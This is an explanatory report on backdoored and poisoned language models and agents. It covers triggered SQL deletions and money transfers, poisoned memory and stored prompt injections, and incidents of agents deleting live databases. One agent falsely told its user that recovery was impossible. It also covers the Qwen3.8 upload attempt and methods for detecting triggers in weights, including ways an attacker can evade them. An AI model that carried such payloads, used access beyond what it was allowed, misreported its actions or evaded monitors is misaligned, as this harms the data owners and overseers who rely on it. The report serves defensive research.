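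These figures come from a model with 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The deletion also worked in 80.5% of tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had trained to recognise unsafe content. Most of the poisoned models answered ordinary questions almost as accurately as the clean one. The exception was the model with 0.44% poison, which answered 56.3% correctly against the clean model's 61.5%, a difference that a careful user might notice.

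In the experiments on poisoned web pages and edited neurons, the payload was a fixed command. Here the model had to insert the table name from the user's query. It did this about as well on databases absent from the training data (74.4%) as on those included in it (73.2%). An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the names of the victim's tables to teach a model a rule for building a destructive statement.

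Lin and colleagues also ran their malicious queries through two SQL checkers and reviewed the rules of a third. None of the three would have flagged any of the queries. Deleting a table is valid SQL, so a tool that looks for errors and poor style will pass it. An application that only answers questions never needs to delete a table, so it can use a read-only account, which would stop the attack whatever the model wrote. An agent whose job includes changing the data is harder to protect because it needs write access.

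### Agents that change records

Researchers have tested triggered database writes much less often than triggered commands. Haryati and Zychlinski's survey describes recent work on agent backdoors as moving towards data theft. *BadAgent* included no database tasks.

In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested hidden triggers in SQL agents. They built the agents from three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. Whenever a request contained the word "update", the agent deleted rows from the table it was updating. They tried three existing defences, such as rewording the request, but the agents still deleted rows in 88% to 99% of tests. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to make a harmful change to a database in response to a trigger, but this attack would be hard to hide because anyone who tested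 the agent on a few updates and looked at the table would see rows missing.

Their own defence has the agent's model check whether each action matches the reasoning before it and whether the reasoning as a whole matches the user's request. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 2% and 33%, depending on the model and the version of the attack, and wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of harmless runs.

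Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested less conspicuous changes. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work in a simulated bank, office and personal computer. The triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. Some payloads were obvious, such as deleting a stored file, and others were subtle, such as changing a password or transferring money. Both kinds worked in about 100% of triggered tests and never ran without the trigger. The researchers checked the simulated records after each run, so these figures count completed changes, not just suspicious text.

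This suggests that a quiet payload need not be harder to plant than a loud one. But the conditions favoured the attacker, since half of the training examples were poisoned and each payload was a simple call to a tool the model had used in training. The model also wrote in its reasoning that it had detected a trigger, which would help anyone monitoring it. To alter records through SQL, an attacker would have to target the right table, column and row, which none of these three studies tested.

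Huang and colleagues ran the Qwen3 experiments mainly to test whether a defender could remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They added a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger they chose, then removed it through further training. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and removing it eliminated nearly all the rest. Even when this works, the company still has to find and correct anything the model wrote to the database beforehand.

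### Stored text that comes back

Text in a database can influence an agent each time the agent reads it. The closest evidence on the strength of this effect comes from January 2026 experiments by Feng and colleagues. With a GPT-based model, they reported trigger persistence of about 44% for planning attacks, which put the trigger in the agent's plan; 78% for memory attacks, which put it in documents the agent retrieves; and 60% for tool attacks, which put it in a tool's output or the surroundings the agent observes.

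The word "persistence" is misleading here. The percentages are average attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They don't measure how many steps a trigger lasted. Each run covered a single task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger survives from one session to the next.

The averages combine results from two small GPT models on question answering, coding and simulated driving. They leave out a web task in which no attack succeeded in more than 9% of runs on the one GPT model tested. In the coding task, where the attacker's goals included deleting a database, the three memory attacks succeeded in 59% to 98% of runs. One tool attack succeeded in 79% of runs on one model and 87% on the other, while a second succeeded in about 4% on each. Memory attacks also had the highest average on Claude, Gemini and Qwen models,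 though by only one percentage point on Qwen. Tool attacks did slightly better on DeepSeek models.

Memory attacks probably work well because the agent can retrieve the same poisoned text at several steps of a task. Poisoned text in a database record that an agent consults on every job would have a similar advantage. But in these experiments the researchers put the text in memory themselves, and did not test whether a tampered model would write it.

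Attackers have several ways to get such text into storage. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planting it in an agent's long-term memory through ordinary conversation, in a form that the agent retrieves only when a later request contains the trigger, so testing the agent with other requests would not reveal it. *MalTool* (2026) covers malicious tools that add records to an agent's memory or delete them. An attacker may need no special access if the database accepts text from the public. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of a merchant who hides an instruction to delete the users table in the description of a tea. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and deletes the table.

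The tea example is a prompt injection, but a backdoored agent with write access could use stored text in a similar way. If it copied its own trigger into customer notes, reading them could activate the backdoor in every agent running the same checkpoint. Replacing the checkpoint with a clean model would make those notes harmless. If the agent had instead written an instruction into the notes, the clean model might still follow it, so the company would also have to clean the database. This is a plausible extension of the experiments, but none of them tested it.

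### Databases deleted by accident

Agents have deleted live databases in several reported cases. None of the cases described here involved a hidden trigger or a model that had been tampered with. They show how much harm an agent with write access can do, but they are not evidence of how likely a backdoor is.

In July 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database of business contacts belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days, according to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. The agent's false statement could have done further damage if Lemkin had believed it and stopped trying. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion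 unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. According to NDTV (2025), he also said that backups let users restore their data with one click.

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) gives Crane's account. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore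 was three months old. He spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Nobody had deliberately given the agent permission to do this. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent used an older API that deleted the volume at once. Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere. It later restored the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane had the data back on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

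Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and wiped its database. The backups restored only part of the data.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data-security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. A failure rate can't be calculated from this count without knowing how many agents were in use.

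A backdoor could use the same token and command, so accidents are a fair guide to the harm a triggered deletion could do, though they may understate it because an attacker can choose the moment and the target. Accidents are also easier to investigate. When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it described the deletion and its mistakes, whereas the backdoored models in *SilentCall* left the harmful call out of their replies.

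### Deletion and quiet alteration

Loud and quiet payloads differ most in how long they take to detect. The table's deletion estimates are based on the Replit and PocketOS cases. Neither case involved a quiet alteration, so the other estimates are based on how companies usually discover such changes.

| Payload | Likely first sign | Likely detection time | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted table or database | Software stops working | Minutes to hours | Restore a backup, if one survives |
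| Changed payment details | A supplier reports a missing payment | Weeks | Correct the record and try to recover the money |
| Added access rights | A review of accounts, or visible misuse | Weeks to months, or never | Remove the access and trace how the intruder used it |

Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. If it notices a deletion the same day, it can restore the previous night's copy and lose less than a day of work. If it discovers an altered account number after 20 days, it still has a clean copy, but restoring the whole database would erase 20 days of legitimate changes. To keep those changes, staff would have to compare the old copy with the current one and decide which differences were wrong. After 30 days, the company no longer has a backup from before the alteration.

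A log of every write would help if the agent could not alter it. But the log would list a bad change under the agent's account, alongside thousands of legitimate ones. If the agent makes bad changes only in response to a rare trigger, staff might have to check every entry.

Correcting the record also doesn't undo the effects it has already had. The bank may be unable to recover a payment, and someone with stolen access may have copied files or created another account. Added access rights, like stolen credentials, keep working without the model.

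An attacker who uses the agent to delete data also loses the backdoor, because staff will read the agent's log and may warn others who use the same checkpoint. A subtle alteration can earn money and leave the backdoor in place for months, so an attacker who wants money would probably prefer it, while a saboteur might accept discovery.

Quiet payloads have drawbacks for the attacker too. Companies store their data differently, and a statement with the wrong column name fails. An attacker could target a popular accounting package whose table layout is public, but would then reach only the companies that use it. The attacker must also supply an account number for the stolen money. If that number is stored in the model's weights, it will appear in every victim's records, and a bank that connects two complaints can freeze the account.

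The defence that Li and colleagues tested was less reliable when the payload resembled the user's task, as was the judge that reviewed the uploads in *SilentCall*. Up to 48% of the attacks got past the defence when a shopping agent always chose one brand for users who asked for sneakers, compared with at most 33% when an agent deleted rows. A database agent asked to change a supplier's contact details could exploit the same weakness by also changing the bank account in the same update. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare each new value with what the user supplied, preferably before the change takes effect.

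## The Qwen upload attempt and the search for a real case

In every case described so far, researchers planted the backdoor in a model they controlled. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident that some readers took for a backdoor in a model already in wide use. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, one of Alibaba's newest models tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test, just after it had ruled out using any tools in its written reasoning. Cohere could not tell whether someone had designed this behaviour or it was left over from training.

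### The upload attempt

The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is open-weight, and by late October people had downloaded it more than three million times from the model hub Hugging Face (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Cohere was running it through a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a script with curl, a command-line transfer tool, and then runs it.

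According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a bucket (a named storage area) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. The string contained nothing the model had just found on the machine.

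Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a correct detection rule when Cohere ran it again. A service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls a week. If the calls are independent, a tester would need to make about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The low rate is not evidence against a backdoor, because it covers all of Cohere's calls and a hidden trigger might be missing from nearly all of them. The clean rerun is slightly more informative, because a strong backdoor with its trigger in the prompt should have fired again. But one rerun would probably miss a weak backdoor, like the rare-string one that Hu and colleagues planted, which fired on fewer than 2% of attempts.

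To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own recorded work hundreds of times and let it continue. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to contact the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials, although the sandbox had none.

Cohere then added the option that tells curl to save a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files for others. Most of the increase occurred because a command to save a download makes little sense without an address. Among completions with an address, the watchlist share only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

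### Reactions from researchers and Alibaba

Many specialists thought an accident was more likely, and Franzen (2026) quotes several of them in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the upload was a by-product of training and called the story overblown. A security specialist who posts as Kostas suggested that the model might have imitated an attack to see what traces the attack left in the logs. People who write detection rules do test them this way. But Franzen points out that the rule was meant to catch a download followed by execution, while the model attempted an upload.

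*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Syzov, 2026) describes how training could create such a habit. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of these environments stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could learn to put files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training simulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

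VentureBeat, Franzen's publication, sent a request to the bucket and received a reply that no such bucket existed. It may have existed during the test, and Cohere has not established who controlled it, if anyone did. Cohere has a commercial interest in the story because it sells models to governments that might otherwise use free Chinese ones, but it released a recording of the incident and a script for repeating the completions. The recording ends before the result of the upload appears.

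Alibaba offered no explanation in the first days. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the company was not immediately available for comment, and Alibaba had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by the time Cornelißen wrote.

### Replaying the command

The security company Check Point replayed the upload 64 times to test whether the destination was fixed, and published the results on 29 October in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the researchers kept the recorded text up to and including the test string and removed the destination, so the model had to supply an address. It produced 52 different hosts, some of which were invalid or looked like machines on a local network. No single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in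 about 20% of the replays.

This doesn't fit well with a backdoor like those in most of the experiments, where the model learned one command with one address. Any trigger in the task was presumably still there in every replay, so the model should usually have written the same address. An attacker also gains nothing from an upload to a host that doesn't exist. The model could still have learned an address weakly, so that it competes with ordinary guesses, but the result makes a reliably learned address unlikely.

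Check Point also started some replays earlier. Before the upload, the model had run a command to check whether curl and a similar tool, wget, were installed. Swapping the two names in that command changed how often the model then contacted the network with curl. Sensitivity to this trivial detail fits a loose habit better than a response to one particular cue.

All these replays began after the model had started a tool call. They show what it tends to write from that point, but not how often a fresh task would lead to an upload. Cohere's completions have the same limitation.

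### Later measurements

Vals AI, which evaluates models, later searched its past test records and found requests to the Alibaba proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's completion test and found the address in 253 of 31,000 completions (0.8%) from one Qwen3.8 model and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. The behaviour therefore seems to be new in version 3.8. That doesn't favour either explanation, since someone could have added a backdoor to the new version. But the addresses in Vals AI's records contained dates from a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the addresses came from the training environments.

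The newsletter forumai reported an experiment that examined what the requests contained. In 512 sandboxed runs, a Qwen3.8 model tried to open a web page and received a false message that access was forbidden. In 74 runs (14.5%), it then tried the Alibaba proxy. None of these requests contained any part of the page's address, so they could not fetch the page or reveal what the model was reading. With an open network, they would have disclosed only the machine's address and the time. The model's reasoning did not mention Alibaba in any of the 74 runs, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed all of them.

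Models apparently repeat addresses that were common in their training data, which also makes naming Alibaba less peculiar. The blog int8 published a test in which four models each completed 100,000 curl commands. An older Qwen model named an OpenAI server about as often as it named Alibaba Cloud, and nobody suspects OpenAI of planting its address there. A Chinese model whose developer has no cloud business also named Alibaba Cloud, though only a thirteenth as often as Qwen did.

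### Evidence that would separate a backdoor from a habit

The table shows what each explanation would lead an investigator to expect.

| Evidence | Planted backdoor | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Examples that pair a cue with an upload | Ordinary tasks that used Alibaba's servers |
| Effect of changing the prompt | One cue turns the behaviour on and off | Many small changes shift the rate |
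| Destination | An address that someone had registered and was watching | Varied addresses, many of them useless |
| Content of the request | Passwords, files or other valuable data | Placeholders or nothing |

The training records would be the most direct evidence, and only Alibaba has them. It also runs the cloud service, so it may be able to find out whether the bucket ever existed and who owned it. Outsiders have to rely on the model's behaviour. So far the destinations, the contents and the response to small changes all suggest a habit, though none of this is conclusive. An intruder might well send a harmless test string first to check that a connection works, and the model did check whether its upload had succeeded, but an engineer setting up a file transfer would do the same.

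If a cue reliably triggered the upload and the destination address was registered, that would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but no number of clean runs could prove that a model has none.

### Containment under either explanation

The company running an agent doesn't need to know what caused the upload attempt before it limits the agent's network access, because the harness would run the upload command whatever the cause. In Cohere's test, the sandbox stopped the upload even though no one knew the cause, but on a developer's laptop with an ordinary connection, the request would have gone out.

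An attacker can also exploit a model's accidental habits. If a model often generates the same unused storage name, an attacker might be able to register that name and collect whatever agents later send there. An attacker who controlled a server that the model contacts by mistake could return malicious instructions. Neither attack would require influencing the model's training.

The cause matters more for what the company does next. If it learned that the model had a backdoor, it would have to stop using that model, distrust others from the same source, and search old logs for earlier thefts. If the cause were a harmless habit, it might keep the model and block the requests. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next during the investigation, which is sensible while the cause is unknown. A company that uses the model only for chat, with no tools, faces much less risk.

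### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a different irregularity in another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers added details to coding tasks that should not have affected the code, such as where the customer was based. Without these details, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43%, or 8 percentage points in absolute terms.

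The model also refused about 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. In some cases, it planned a complete answer in its reasoning before refusing.

The finding resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic, but its payload would be of little use to an attacker. Most programs written for the Tibetan system had no more flaws than usual, and an attacker would not know which programs were vulnerable or how. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It pointed out that Chinese rules require AI services to respect official values. Training a model to avoid certain subjects may give it negative associations with them, which could lower the quality of unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar side effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment. The political details might also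 distract the model simply because they are odd, which researchers could check by comparing them with equally odd but harmless ones.

Whatever the cause, code for some customers was more likely to be unsafe. The 19% figure matters more to most users, because nearly one program in five needed correcting even when the prompt contained nothing political.

### Confirmed cases and easier attacks

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoored agent in real use. Microsoft has reported no sign of attackers using Lazarus, the method that edits a few neurons. The evidence on Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 suggests accidents.

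Sceptics can argue that this is unsurprising, because attackers have easier options. Prompt injection requires no access to the model and already happens outside the laboratory. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud service used prompts to ask visiting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company called the prompts an anti-abuse measure and promised to stop. They came from a website, not a model's weights, so they are not evidence that Qwen has a backdoor. They show that an organisation can ask other people's agents for private data without tampering with any model.

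Ordinary malware is easy to distribute too. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a file uploaded on 27 March 2026 under the name of a Qwen model. The file was about 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, and contained code to give an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had been downloaded 108 times when the researchers reported it three days later, and Hugging Face then removed it. Neither this attacker nor the intruders who altered Claude Code's configuration files at cryptocurrency companies needed any knowledge of neural networks.

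The argument is strongest for a criminal who wants to break into as many machines as possible. It is weaker for someone who already trains or handles a model, such as a dishonest employee, because they have already done the hardest part of planting a backdoor. They may also value what a backdoored model can do that the easier methods can't, such as pass a malware scan, wait for a particular date, and reach machines that block suspicious web pages. As companies get better at stopping injected prompts and malicious files, tampering with weights may become relatively more attractive.

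The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that none exist. Suppose that d is the chance that someone would have found and published a case if there were one. If false reports are negligible, the absence of any report changes the odds that a case exists as follows:

odds after the silence = odds before × (1 − d)

If d is 90%, the lack of reported cases cuts the odds to a tenth, but if d is 5%, it barely changes them. The true value of d is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Hubs routinely scan files for malicious code, but few users test a model's weights for hidden behaviour. Cohere noticed the Qwen upload because it logged the commands its sandbox blocked, and many companies keep no such log. A victim who discovered that a password had been stolen would probably suspect malware or a careless employee before the model.

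But a low d doesn't make backdoors common. It means the lack of reports should barely change anyone's initial estimate of how common they are. That estimate still has to come from what attackers can do and what they stand to gain.

### Banning models by country of origin

The Qwen incident came at a time of heavy reliance on Chinese models. They accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to March 2026, according to Hugging Face figures cited by Cohere. A week before Cohere's post, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Cohere asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions also cover Chinese models that run on government computers.

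A government could go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This could affect many companies. According to Cohere, thousands of engineering teams have chosen to run open-weight models on their own servers, and a growing share of them use Chinese models, which are capable and cheap.

One reason to judge a model by its origin is that the model itself is hard to inspect. The developer controls every stage of training, and a buyer can't tell from the finished model everything it was trained to do. Running the model on the buyer's own servers stops the developer from seeing the data directly, but it doesn't remove a backdoor. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on why many companies avoid Chinese models even when they can run them on their own servers. Without the training data, they can't conclusively rule out that a model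 would put backdoors into the code it writes. Chinese law also obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. A power grid operator or defence contractor may therefore be justified in choosing another supplier before anyone has proved wrongdoing, because the damage could be severe and the proof might come too late.

The main weakness of an origin rule is that it covers only who first trained a model, and many other people may have changed it since. Bot Mutiny reports more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. A ban that named only Alibaba's own releases would miss these, while a ban on all derivatives would require American companies to know the ancestry of every model they buy. Choosing a model first trained by an American company would not protect a buyer from someone who altered a later copy. Zeng and colleagues planted commands in a Google model as well as in Qwen. The malware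 disguised as Qwen2 connected to an attacker's machine on Amazon's cloud in Singapore, so neither a model's label nor a server's location reliably identifies who is behind an attack.

The Qwen upload adds little to the case for a ban. Neither Cohere nor its critics showed that Alibaba had intended it, and Cohere published no comparable tests of American models. In a post that Franzen quotes, the AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be equally suspicious if a future Cohere model generated code pointing to Cohere's own training systems.

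A ban also has security drawbacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warns that if American companies and universities cannot obtain Chinese models, they cannot test them or use them for their own defence, and that the harm may become apparent only during an incident. Researchers found the oddities in Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 because they could run both models freely. A rule limited to government contracts and critical systems would not affect most of that research, provided it exempted laboratories that do government-funded work.

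Although Cohere has an interest in the matter, Zhang told TechCrunch that he was not asking for full regulation of open-weight models. He advised companies to treat them like any other program downloaded from the internet. F5's *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards* likewise treats malicious model files as a problem for open-weight models from every country. For the most sensitive systems, a buyer can reasonably exclude suppliers whose governments might force them to cooperate, and still check and confine the remaining models.

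## Checking a model for triggers before deployment

A company that tests a model on ordinary work before deploying it will usually miss a backdoor, because the tests don't contain the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found hardly any loss of performance on ordinary tasks, so a tester has to find the trigger to see the backdoor.

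Blind guessing won't find a trigger that is an arbitrary string. A small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 185,000 years. Some backdoors respond to part of the trigger, which makes the search easier, but a tester can't count on this.

Hughes and colleagues tried to speed up the search by assuming that the tester knows what bad behaviour to look for. They used three methods that repeatedly adjust a string to make that behaviour more likely. The methods never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

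Trying candidates one at a time identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. With about 24,000 candidates and 150 prompts for each, this took some 3.6 million runs per model. A tester could try every single token this way, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Some of the poisoned models also gave unusual results on tests of truthfulness or became easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert a tester to a problem. None of the backdoors involved tools, so it is unclear whether an agentic backdoor would leave similar signs.

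### Comparing a model with its original

If a publisher describes a model as an exact copy of a known release, a tester only has to compare the two files' hashes. But many models on public hubs are fine-tuned or compressed versions, so their weights should differ from the original's, and the tester has to decide whether the differences look normal. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs make this comparison, because fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout the model, while a neuron edit makes large changes to a few sets of weights.

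An edit can stand out in a model's weights even when it barely affects ordinary behaviour. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, so that a trigger made it print a short marker. The model's most likely next token did not change on any of eight ordinary prompts, but comparing its weights with the original's revealed a large outlier.

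Poisoned fine-tuning is harder to spot because it spreads its changes among those made by the legitimate training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a token to which the model has become unusually sensitive. The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and calculates a score s(t) for how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token t. The raw scores are of little use, since they mostly reflect the original model. Even two clean fine-tuned versions ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original:

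z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) / σ(t)

Here m(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score among the clean versions. The method discards punctuation and short fragments, then reports the token with the highest z, all without running the suspect model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger". It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models and flagged none of six clean models.

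Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it by penalising high scores during the poisoned training. The method then never found the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time. The backdoor also survived when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, with the attack still succeeding 97% of the time.

Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a model with 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Khilar, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a large US research programme on backdoor detection, also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with references available and much less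 well on large, complex ones.

All these comparisons work only if the original model is clean. If the poisoned text was in the pretraining data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the original model contains the backdoor too, and subtracting its weights would hide the backdoor.

### Scanning the weights without an original

Zeng and colleagues tested two ways to detect their own Lazarus edits without a clean copy for comparison. They used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. In the first test, an AI agent received one checkpoint and had up to two hours to inspect its weights, run it, and judge whether someone had tampered with it. The agent did not know the trigger, the payload or where to look.

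| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 96 |

The remaining audits ended without a verdict. Astra was rarely wrong when it flagged a model, but it never declared one clean, so it could not approve any for use. Opus 5.5 approved most of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones.

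Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, also had trouble identifying clean models. It labelled all 17 of them "suspicious", along with one of the five tampered models. It labelled the other four tampered models "backdoored". An investigator could use the "backdoored" label to decide where to look, but the "suspicious" label is almost no help in telling tampered models from clean ones.

Zeng and colleagues' other approach was a simple statistical classifier that reads only the weights of the last layer. It combines five measurements. Three come from the way the edit works, which the section on neuron editing describes:

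- whether a neuron's gate and up weights point in the same direction
- whether its down weights match a particular output token
- whether its down weights are unusually large

The other two measurements, which AI agents helped to find, check whether the sizes of a neuron's three sets of weights are unusual in combination. The researchers fitted the classifier on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. With only the first three measurements, it flagged 80.0% of the edited ones at the same false-positive rate.

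There is a mathematical reason to expect large weights. An edited neuron has to push the model's output hard enough to make its token win, and small weights can't produce a large push. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the attacker uses exactly one neuron for each of the command's P tokens, every edited neuron satisfies

‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴)

The left side is the product of the sizes of the neuron's gate, up and down weights. On the right, h₁ to h_P are the vectors entering the last layer as the model writes the command, and γ measures how strong and how distinct the neurons' pushes are. If the attacker spreads the work over more neurons, the guaranteed minimum for the largest product shrinks in proportion to their number. This might make the edit less conspicuous, but the researchers did not test this.

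The 91.4% figure applies only to this family of edits. The edited checkpoints in the test were variants of the same three models used to fit the classifier, and many differed only in their training settings. The classifier would not detect an edit to an earlier layer, and the researchers did not test it on backdoors planted through poisoned data.

#### How many alarms are real

Suppose that a model hub holds 10,000 checkpoints and that attackers have edited 10 of them in this way. The classifier would flag about 9 of the 10. It would also flag 9.7% of the 9,990 clean checkpoints, or about 969. The share of alarms that are real would be

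9 / (9 + 969) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier is right about nine times in ten on both clean and edited models, but more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Clean models are so much more common that the roughly one in ten it flags by mistake would far outnumber all the edited ones.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the estimate comes from only 31 clean checkpoints. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, the hub would get about 200 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. The figure of 10 edited checkpoints is made up, since nobody knows how many there are.

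A hub could still use a scan like this to narrow 10,000 checkpoints to 978, then examine those with a slower method. If it gave all 978 to GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, Astra would flag about 7 edited checkpoints and 9 clean ones, and miss two or three edited ones that the classifier had caught. Human experts could investigate the 16 flagged models. In practice, the two methods might make some of the same mistakes, because both look for odd patterns in the weights.

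An alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If intruders had write access to a company's model storage and investigators put the chance that they had edited the checkpoint at 50%, an alarm would raise it to about 90%. False alarms also matter less to a company choosing among several similar models, because it can reject any that the scan flags.

In the hub example, a checkpoint that passes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such an edit, down from 1 in 1,000. Passing doesn't lower the chance that the checkpoint contains another kind of backdoor.

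### Microsoft's scanner for poisoned models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which tries to recover the trigger by running the model. The scanner relies on the fact that models can memorise parts of their training data and often leak poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model produces text of its own, which may include poisoned training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. It then collects strings that recur in the output and scores each one as a possible trigger. In simplified form, the score for a string x is

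L(x) = a·A(x) + b·H(x) + c·D(x)

where a, b and c are fixed weights. A(x) measures how much attention the model pays to x while processing the rest of the prompt. Poisoned models tend to process a trigger almost separately, so this value is low for a real one. H(x) measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. D(x) measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after x is added. The scanner tests the ten strings with the lowest scores to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

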